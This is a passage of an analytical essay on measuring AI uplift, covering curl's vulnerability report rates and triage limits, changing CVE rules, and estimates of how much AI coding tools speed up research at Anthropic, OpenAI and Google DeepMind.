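The pause also gives some idea of how much other work the reports had been delaying. In an email on June 5, 2026, Stenberg apologized for leaving contributors' changes unreviewed, explaining that security work had taken up his time. The June release contained fewer new features than the team had wanted. In July the maintainers returned to some of that work and took a vacation. As at Mozilla, the delayed work counts against any uplift.

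Stenberg had expected a rush of saved-up reports in August. In his email of April 18, 2026, he gave the rate as one report every 20 hours, which would have produced about 40 in 33 days. The first report arrived within half an hour of reopening, but according to his email of August 8, 2026, only seven came in that week.

Seven reports in a week is fairly normal. At one report every 20 hours, a week averages 8.4, and chance alone would give seven or fewer about 40% of the time. In April, Stenberg had described a week with seven reports as "intense". The absence of the other 40 does need explaining. The following week was also quiet, though his email of August 14, 2026 gives no count for it.

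There are several possible explanations, and each of them predicts something different:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People stopped searching curl while it was closed | Reporters found the August bugs after the reopening, not in July |
| People took their efforts to other projects | The same reporters sent more reports elsewhere in July |
| Earlier searches had used up the easy bugs | Newly found bugs are mostly recent, and a fresh scan of July's code finds little |
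| Searchers were on vacation | Similar projects that never closed were also quiet in August |
| Chance | The lull is no longer than earlier ones |

Most of this evidence is unpublished, but what is available counts against the idea that the bugs had run out. On August 14, 2026, curl had three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. That release, on September 2, covered ten, so the team must have confirmed about seven more in under three weeks. By September 5, Stenberg described an "extensive queue", most of it from the security company Aisle.

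The age of the bugs also suggests that tools had not run out of old ones to find. Stenberg argues that once tools have found nearly everything, only new bugs will be left, so the age of newly reported vulnerabilities should drop. In his email of June 26, 2026, he put the median age at over six years, and one flaw in the June release dated from March 2001. However, these figures predate the pause, and newer tools may have been able to find more old bugs in the autumn, so a temporary shortage in August is still possible.

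Chance is a poor explanation for 40 missing reports, though it may have played some part in the second week. In late April, curl also went several days without a report, and Stenberg mentioned in an email of April 24, 2026 that people joked that higher AI prices had kept searchers away. June had a slow week too.

The most plausible explanation is probably that people stopped searching. A researcher who has spent a month on a bug will save it until the project reopens, but someone who can have an AI system search a program and write the report in an afternoon has no reason to do so in July, while the project isn't accepting reports. If that is right, the number of reports depends partly on how willing the project is to accept them.

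### What individual tools found

curl's maintainers have published results for three separate searches in 2026:

| Search | Findings | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| Security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Someone with access to Mythos Preview ran the May scan for curl. The resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After a few hours, the curl team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already covers, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't call vulnerabilities, and nearly all of these were correct.

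Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". One scan of one program is weak evidence for that, and curl was a hard target because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in it over the previous eight to ten months. In October 2025 alone, the team finished checking 809 possible issues from ZeroPath and Aisle, and Stenberg reported in an email on October 17 that about 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real problems. He also points out that the earlier tools had more bugs, and easier ones, to find.

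The samples are also too small to rank the tools. If the findings are treated as random draws from everything a tool would report, one confirmation out of five is compatible with a long-run confirmation rate from under 1% to 72%. For five out of 45, the range is about 4% to 24%, which includes the 15–16% of reports that curl was confirming in the spring.

A confirmation rate also doesn't measure how serious the flaws are. In September Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS-Scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely, but curl rated the flaw's severity high, its first such rating since October 2023, and brought forward its October release because of it. That report isn't among the 45, but it probably did more for curl's users than the whole November batch.

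Aisle has found 35 published CVEs in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person. A single Aisle audit produced 24 of them, and 18 of those apparently went out in the October release, which had 22 in total. If so, curl's record month mostly reflects one company's decision to use skilled people and its own AI tools on one program. If Aisle had picked a different project, October might have looked like an ordinary month.

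### Where a bug becomes a vulnerability

A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave. It is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it to harm someone. Almost any bug might help an attacker under strange enough circumstances, so somebody has to decide which bugs count as vulnerabilities. The curl project rates vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and calls anything below low "just a bug".

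Stenberg describes a borderline case between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug. When curl connects to a website, it checks that the site's security certificate matches the address. If a user typed ".example.com", with nothing before the first dot, a bug made curl accept a certificate for any address with that ending. The internet's address system can't look up such a name, so an attacker would generally need some control over the victim's own computer or network. curl fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to assign it a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which runs the CVE program, and MITRE sided with curl in June. The ruling determined whether the fix would add to the CVE count, though it made no difference to the code's safety.

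Finders have a reason to push for CVEs because they get credit for them, while maintainers have to write an advisory for each one and, when overloaded, have a motive to reject borderline reports. Stenberg says he is restrained in issuing CVEs for curl because each one sends security teams all over the world to update their software. The appeals process limits how strict curl can be, because someone else can assign the CVE if curl turns down a real vulnerability.

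The November batch shows how much depends on this line. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the 45 findings came out as follows:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last of these proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, identified something that needed fixing. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports to curl had been "just a bug", and adding the vulnerabilities brings the share that identified real mistakes to a bit under 60%. OSS-Scanner was much better than the usual reporter at finding real mistakes, but it labeled far too many of them vulnerabilities. This helps reconcile Anthropic's figure of 94% real findings with maintainers' complaints, since a batch can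 be 91% real findings but only 11% vulnerabilities.

curl was also moving the line at the time. That autumn the team had begun to require more of a low-severity vulnerability, so the November batch faced a stricter test than the spring reports. If the old rule would have accepted just two of the 36 bugs, the confirmation rate would have been 7 out of 45, or 15.6%, the same as in April. The published figures therefore can't show that the scanner did worse than earlier reporters. To find out, curl could mix a sample of spring reports with the November ones, hide where each came from, and have maintainers judge them all by the same rule.

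### Triage capacity

Even with a fixed rule, a team can only count what it has time to check. In the simplest model, a team with no backlog processes the smaller of two numbers each month:

reports processed = min(reports arriving, triage capacity)

Suppose better AI tools raise arrivals from 30 a month to 300, and the team doubles its capacity in response.

| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
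| Reports arriving | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Triage capacity | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| Reports processed | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| Added to the backlog | 0 | 240 | |

The published output only doubles, even though people are finding ten times as much. If the tools then improved again and arrivals rose to 600, the output wouldn't change.

An emergency team has the opposite effect. Suppose arrivals later fall back to 30 a month, 240 old reports are waiting, and the organization brings in enough people to process 150 a month. The team processes 150 reports in each of the first two months, five times the rate of new discoveries, and then output drops back to 30. If the organization introduced an AI system in the same month as the team, the cleared backlog would be counted as part of the system's uplift in a before-and-after figure.

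Bad reports can reduce the number of vulnerabilities a team confirms, and so the number of fixes users get, even when more people are searching with more powerful tools. If the team can review 30 reports a month and 15% of them are true, it confirms 4.5 vulnerabilities a month. If many more bad reports arrive and lower the true share to 5%, and the team reviews reports in the order they arrive, it confirms 1.5.

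According to Stenberg's slides, a report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. If each report took one person eight hours, April's 8.4 reports a week would take about 67 hours, compared with the 50 that Stenberg normally works. October's ten a day would take 560 hours a week, which would require more than eleven people working as long as he does. The security team had seven members in September 2025, several of whom usually look at each report.

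Actual capacity varies because people can work longer or drop other tasks. The curl team did both in the spring. It also stopped assessing reports for a few days before the September release to prepare it. A drop in confirmations in late August could therefore mean only that the team was busy releasing fixes for vulnerabilities it had already confirmed.

An organization can make its output easier to interpret by publishing how many reports it received, processed and still had waiting each month. If the backlog is growing, the number processed mostly reflects how many reports the staff can handle. If the backlog is shrinking, some of the processed reports describe older discoveries. The number processed is a useful guide to the current rate of discovery only when the backlog stays about level.

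### Changed rules in public registers

After the days with about ten new reports each that Stenberg describes in his email of October 24, 2026, curl could no longer handle the load. The project decided that people should report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high and critical ones would stay private on HackerOne. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) estimates that over 90% of past submissions were below high severity. The number of valid reports on HackerOne could therefore fall by more than 90% after October 26 purely because of this change. Adding the two sites' totals could count some reports twice, because curl closes minor ones on HackerOne and asks the reporter to resubmit them on GitHub.

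The number of CVEs assigned to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rose from a few hundred in 2023 to more than 3,000 in 2024. The kernel's developers had begun assigning their own CVEs in February 2024. They believe almost any kernel bug might affect security, so they assign a CVE to any fix that looks as if it could matter. Linux had not become ten times more dangerous, nor had anyone become ten times better at finding its bugs. If a company had released an AI bug finder for the kernel that February, a before-and-after comparison would have shown a roughly tenfold increase in CVEs even if the tool had found nothing.

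The two projects now have nearly opposite policies. curl declines to issue a CVE when an attack would need absurd circumstances, while the kernel's developers issue one if they can't rule an attack out. We can therefore learn little about which code is safer, or which project makes better use of AI, by comparing their CVE totals.

A register can also change without any change in the flaws it lists. The US National Vulnerability Database takes CVE entries and adds details such as severity scores and the names of affected products. In February 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database, sharply reduced this work, and thousands of entries accumulated without those details. In April 2026 the institute announced that it would prioritize flaws that attackers are known to use, and software that the federal government uses or considers critical. The other flaws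 still appear in the database, but a search for high-severity flaws in a particular product can miss them if nobody has added a score or a product name. The count from such a search may therefore fall only because the analysts are behind.

Campbell described the same problem with police records in *Reforms as Experiments*. Around 1960, Orlando Wilson took over the Chicago police and reformed how they recorded crime. Recorded thefts of less than $50 then rose steeply. The most likely reason is that the police had started recording thefts they used to leave out, but someone who saw only the graph might have concluded that the new chief had caused a crime wave.

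One way to check a rise in recorded crime like Chicago's is to compare it with murders, which police can seldom leave out of their records. They can easily leave out a stolen bicycle, so if recorded thefts jump while murders hold steady, the first thing to suspect is a change in record keeping. Software has no perfect equivalent, though flaws that attackers have already used come closest, because maintainers can hardly dismiss them as theoretical. Since there are few such flaws, it would be more practical for most projects to keep a sample of old reports and judge them again whenever the rules change.

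## Code output as a measure of faster AI research

The curl team rejects most of the reports it receives, so AI tools can't raise its count of vulnerabilities just by producing more text. When a company counts its own code, its own engineers decide what to merge (add to the shared codebase), with no outside maintainer to reject it, and every merged line adds to the total. AI companies publish these counts anyway, because if AI is speeding up AI development, much more capable models could arrive sooner than most people expect.

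### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model.

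Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in its code output "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also says that it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, which removes one motive for padding. Code volume rose steeply elsewhere too. Anthropic notes that developers on the hosting site GitHub made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and were on pace for 14 billion a year by mid-2026, but few people would conclude from this that programmers had become 14 times as productive.

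The page gives the baseline for the eightfold rise as 2024 in one passage and 2021–2025 in another. The two differ because output per engineer was flat through 2024, then climbed to 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025. If it averaged 1.75 times the old level over 2025, an eightfold rise over 2024 is about a sevenfold rise over the five-year average. The discrepancy is small compared with the other uncertainties, but 2024 is the better baseline to quote because it more closely fits Anthropic's chart.

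The 80% figure is a poor guide to uplift. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now merges 100 a day, 80 of them written by Claude, the AI share has risen from zero to 80% but output hasn't changed. The figure is also approximate. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code merged to production. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from automatic code generators.

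### Who counts as a contributor

Dividing the amount of code by the number of people who write it removes the effect of hiring, which would inflate a raw total. The result depends on who counts as a contributor. Anthropic's chart uses "active contributors", meaning everyone who has written code in the previous twelve months.

A hypothetical company has 80 full-time engineers who merge 120 lines a day each, and 40 occasional contributors who merge 15 each. The average is 85 lines. If the occasional contributors stop coding and drop out of the count, the average rises to 120, a gain of 41%, although nobody is merging more code than before. If the occasional contributors stay instead, and AI tools allow 120 salespeople and lawyers to merge 15 lines a day each, the company produces 18% more code, but the average falls by 41%, to 50 lines.

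The second case seems more likely at an AI company, where people outside engineering have started to use coding agents. If so, the choice of denominator makes Anthropic's figure too low. People who leave the company also stay in the count for up to a year after their last contribution, which lowers the average a little more.

An average can also hide large differences between people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of AI computation a day by mid-August, while the person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. If code output at Anthropic is that uneven, a few people running many agents at once could account for much of the eightfold rise, and the typical engineer's output may have risen by much less.

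### The fourfold survey estimate

Unlike the code count, the survey was designed to estimate uplift directly. Respondents compared their output with what they would have produced in the same period without AI, so hiring and old trends don't bias the result as they do a before-and-after figure. However, respondents couldn't observe what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than fourfold, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It also cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

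METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in its May review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes a more basic complaint about the fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had first reported it in April with almost no detail about the question, so readers couldn't tell what "productivity" meant. Greenblatt distinguishes several meanings:

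- *Serial labor acceleration* of 4 means that AI helps the company as much as having everyone do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking.
- *Parallel labor acceleration* of 4 means that AI helps as much as having four times as many similar employees. This is worth much less, because a larger staff can't always divide up the work.
- *Current work acceleration* of 4 means that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

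The last of these can be high even when AI adds little. Suppose an engineer spends 39.5 hours on ordinary work without AI, and half an hour having an AI system build a dashboard that would take 20 hours by hand. Without AI, all of this work would take 59.5 hours instead of 40, an acceleration of about 1.5. But nobody would have spent 20 hours on that dashboard, so the company has gained only what the dashboard is worth.

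Greenblatt's own guess for serial labor acceleration was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, though he stresses that his confidence is low. He had put the research engineering figure at 1.6 in *My picture of the present in AI*, which he wrote before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He also believes well-informed Anthropic employees would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. Outsiders can't easily check this, but a survey with precise definitions could test it. In a survey that May, METR (2026) tried to separate the speed of people's work from the value of what they produced.

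### Kwa's estimate from the code count

In July 2026, METR published a post in which its researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code implies about research. The view is Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

Kwa treats a researcher's output, Y, as the product of code, C, and everything else a researcher does, N, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

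Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. The exponent β is the share of research time that went to coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people told him seemed reasonable. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, then

Y after / Y before = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

On these assumptions, each researcher produces 2.83 times as much research.

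The formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, because most cooks can use either. In the Cobb-Douglas function the elasticity is exactly 1. Nobody knows the true value for AI research, so Kwa repeats the calculation for a range of values. Writing g for the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, M for the rise in code output and U for the rise in researcher output,

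U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))
M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For example, if σ is 2 and β is 0.5, then U = 0.5g + 0.5. Setting M = g²/U equal to 8 gives a g of about 4.8 and a U of about 2.9. Kwa's other results are close to this:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time on coding afterward | Rise in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
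| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, extra code is worth less, and researchers who can code faster move their time to other tasks. An eightfold rise in code then requires AI to have made coding enormously faster, and the freed hours go into other useful work. When code is a good substitute, extra code is worth more, but researchers spend more of their time coding. Part of the eightfold rise then comes from those extra hours, so the speed-up per hour is smaller.

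The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly near an eightfold rise (more precisely, at e², or about 7.4). At a twentyfold rise, the formulas give 3.4 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 for one of 2. If Anthropic's code output keeps rising, the calculation will become much less precise.

Anthropic could also narrow down the elasticity by asking its researchers how much of their time they now spend coding. In the table, that share is 17% if the elasticity is 0.5 and 83% if it is 2. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) has a section on this.

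In a second model, Kwa no longer assumes that AI speeds up all code equally. Kwa divides coding into routine work, where mistakes matter little, and important work, which AI speeds up by only the cube root of the routine speed-up. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, an eightfold rise in lines of code requires routine code to be written 22.6 times faster and important code 2.8 times faster. The value of the code then rises about sixfold, and researcher output rises by a factor of 2.49. Raising the share of coding time spent on routine work from 30% to 90% lowers that factor from 2.66 to 2.33.

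### Testing the estimate

The estimate depends much more on what the eightfold figure measures than on the elasticity. The following table applies the simple formula, changing one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Rise in researcher output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.83 |
| New code is 1.83 times as long for the same function | 2.09 |
| Half of the new code is worthless | 2.00 |
| New code is 1.5 times as long, and half of it is worthless | 1.63 |
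| Time on coding rises from 50% to 70% only because people enjoy it | 2.19 |
| Coding took one third of research time before AI | 2.00 |
| AI also speeds up other work by 1.3 times | 3.22 |

AI systems often write more lines than a person would for the same job. The figure of 1.83 comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Kwa warns that the estimate is shaky because it covers only ten developers and its plausible range runs from 1.22 to 2.57. In his model with routine and important code, the same correction puts the rise in researcher output between 1.84 and 2.08.

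Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Output per person reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, and then rose to 5.8 and then 8 times within two quarters. The newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones, so wordiness can't account for that threefold increase. This argument is fairly good, but Kwa acknowledges that as coding gets faster, people have less time to read what the AI system writes, and unread code may become more bloated. Anthropic could check for this by having an AI system remove as many lines as possible from samples of old and new code without changing what the code does.

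Low-value code is harder to measure. Kwa's colleagues at METR now make things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic lists it among the work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise". Without Claude, then, the company would have kept living with those errors. The fixes may have been very useful, but the four-year estimate greatly overstates the time Anthropic saved.

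The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. They may instead write more code because agents have made it fun. In the table's example, AI makes coding 5.7 times faster, and researchers raise their coding time from 50% to 70%. Code output still rises eightfold, but researchers have 40% less time for everything else, and research output rises only 2.19-fold.

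Finally, the assumed 50% comes from an informal poll. If coding took up less than a third of research time before AI, researcher output rose less than twofold, even if the new code is as good as the old. The estimate could also be too low, since Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic.

Kwa concludes that research output has probably more than doubled, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. Nate Rush, who also works at METR, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real code output has risen only about 2.5 times, which is too little to support a doubling of research output. This objection is strong because, although Kwa's result changes little with the elasticity, a couple of moderate corrections to the code count bring it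 well below 2.

### Researcher output and overall progress

AI research also requires a great deal of computing power, and a researcher who codes faster still has to wait for experiments to run. As a rough approximation, Greenblatt suggests

research progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If the company would have the same amount of compute with or without AI assistance, the second factor cancels out. Kwa's estimate then gives

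2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

So a company whose researchers each produce 2.83 times as much would make research progress 1.77 times as fast. To double its progress, its researchers would each need to produce about 3.5 times as much. The exponent is a guess. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values the same 2.83-fold increase would make progress 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast.

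Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better research and the other third to larger training runs, which faster coding doesn't directly enlarge. On that basis, overall AI progress would be (2/3 × 1.77) + 1/3 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code can therefore accompany only about a 50% increase in the speed of AI progress.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its report on Mythos Preview that AI was still "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's progress. This is compatible with the fourfold survey estimate, because in Greenblatt's formula even a true fourfold acceleration of labor would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.75. Anthropic's claim that a doubling would take roughly ten times more uplift than it was seeing is much harder to defend. If the uplift was fourfold, ten times more would be fortyfold, but Greenblatt calculates that about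 5.3-fold would be enough. He suspects that the survey captured a general impression and not any well-defined kind of uplift.

By August the margin was much smaller. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

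METR then made its own assessment, with staff working at Anthropic from August to October, based on the models' capabilities instead of the amount of code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

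This is another before-and-after comparison, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and AI's uplift is 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7. That is close to Kwa's 1.77, but the agreement isn't very reassuring, because the two figures describe different months and either could easily be wrong by a third.

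Outsiders also can't retrace most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

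### Google DeepMind's opposite conclusion

Google DeepMind, another leading AI company, also used AI for most of its coding but reported no such acceleration. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and said that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

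This is good evidence against treating the AI-written share of code as a measure of faster research, because the share was high at both companies. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect at Google DeepMind. Progress in AI may get harder as researchers use up the easy improvements, so a steady trend could mean that AI has prevented a slowdown. A company can therefore have a positive uplift while its rate of progress stays flat, just as the help desk in the opening example had a negative uplift while its output rose.

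Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. By that phrase, the article means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI could help with those tasks without making the whole process much faster, so the interview doesn't directly contradict the October report. The situation may also have changed by late November. But an interview remark without a number is weaker evidence than an index the company had tracked over time.

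Growth in compute complicates all of these comparisons. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. More compute would let researchers run more experiments even if they wrote no more code. OpenAI also doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures of activity.

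### Effort estimates from the Codex repository

OpenAI develops much of Codex in public, so outsiders can examine the changes. Epoch AI studied 7,524 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that OpenAI merged into the Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. For each pull request, three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates, divided that figure evenly among the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

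| Quarter | Days with contributions | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so the last column looks like direct evidence of AI's help. Epoch AI's main comparison is the rise from 2% to 8%, but the first quarter contains only 101 days, so the 2% represents two days. If the comparison starts in the third quarter of 2025 instead, the share rises more than elevenfold. The share has clearly risen since late 2025, but the exact size of the rise depends on a handful of unusual days.

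This method is better than counting lines because the models were told to judge how difficult a change was, so a long list of mechanical edits should get a low estimate. The estimates are still rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest, so many days estimated at 24 hours of work could have been 12. An engineer who works on something for a week and saves it all on Friday would also appear to have done a week's work in one day, with or without AI.

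Epoch AI describes its results as only an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less, or something simpler, instead of spending 30 hours to reproduce what they now make in a day. The study therefore has the same problem with low-value work as Anthropic's code count. Even in the last quarter, about 75% of the days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work, so the most extreme days are not typical.

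More code also doesn't guarantee more finished software. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on software releases. One likely cause is that engineers can't review code as fast as AI now writes it, which has happened at Anthropic.

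### How forecasters use uplift

These disagreements matter for predictions about when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was trying to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group had relied mainly on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, but in mid-2026 it added a method based on coding uplift and gave that method the most weight.

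The simplest version of the method takes the amount by which the uplift factor exceeds 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. One of the group's forecasters put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. That gives

time remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Current uplift has a large effect on the answer:

| Current coding uplift | Months until an automated coder |
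|---|---|
| 1.75 (Greenblatt's guess for research engineering) | 23 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 13 |

The doubling time matters just as much. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend, and the forecaster chose 5 months after considering other researchers' opinions. A doubling time of 3.5 months would shorten the 21 months above to 15.

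The group recognized that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias was growing. That is correct if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion. But the bias could well have grown over those seven months, because agents were taking on more work that nobody would have done by hand. Respondents who counted such work at the full time it would have taken without AI would have exaggerated more each time.

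In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all of its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that estimate is too high, perhaps because it includes gains from compute or reorganization, the new dates are probably too early.

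## Longer time series and comparison groups

An organization can often use its existing records to separate an AI system's effect from other changes. Figures from earlier years show whether output was already rising or had just been unusually low. Figures for people who didn't adopt the system show how their output changed over the same months.

### An unusually bad year

In 1955, 324 people died in car accidents in Connecticut, the highest number of the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their license for 30 days. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving forty lives.

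Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, checked this claim against the state's record from 1951 to 1959. Deaths had also fallen in 1952 and 1954, by almost as much each time, without any crackdown. From 1954 to 1955 they had risen by more than twice as much as they then fell, so a drop of 40 was well within the usual swings. The official case also depended on which month the comparison was made. By the end of June 1956 the state had counted 22 fewer deaths than a year earlier, but by the beginning of September the two years' totals were 194 and 195, and officials started comparing Connecticut with the national trend instead.

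There is a further problem, which is that the high number in 1955 probably prompted the crackdown. A year's deaths depend partly on lasting conditions, such as roads and traffic, and partly on luck. A record year usually has bad luck in it, and the bad luck probably won't repeat, so some fall was likely in 1956 whatever the governor did. This is regression to the mean. If the average and the usual spread stay the same, and r is the correlation between one period and the next, then

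expected next value = average + r × (this value − average)

Suppose a support team closes 100 tickets a month on average, the correlation between consecutive months' counts is 0.4, and the team closed only 70 last month. The expected count for this month is 100 + 0.4 × (70 − 100) = 88, a rise of 26% with no change in how anyone works.

The effect can be just as large when a company picks the worst of many teams. If 20 equally good teams average 100 tickets with a standard deviation of 10, the worst of them will typically close about 81. If luck doesn't carry over, that team will close about 100 the next time, and any tool it received in between will appear to have raised its output by 23%.

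Regression to the mean tends to make an AI tool look better than it is when a bad result prompted its adoption, for example when a company buys a coding assistant after a quarter of missed deadlines or a bug scanner after a breach. The bias runs the other way if managers try the tool on a team that has just had its best quarter. It mostly disappears when something unrelated to past results sets the date. Campbell and Ross give the example of a tornado, whose timing doesn't depend on a town's earlier statistics. A model's release date is similar, which is another reason to doubt that regression to the mean explains the Firefox figures.

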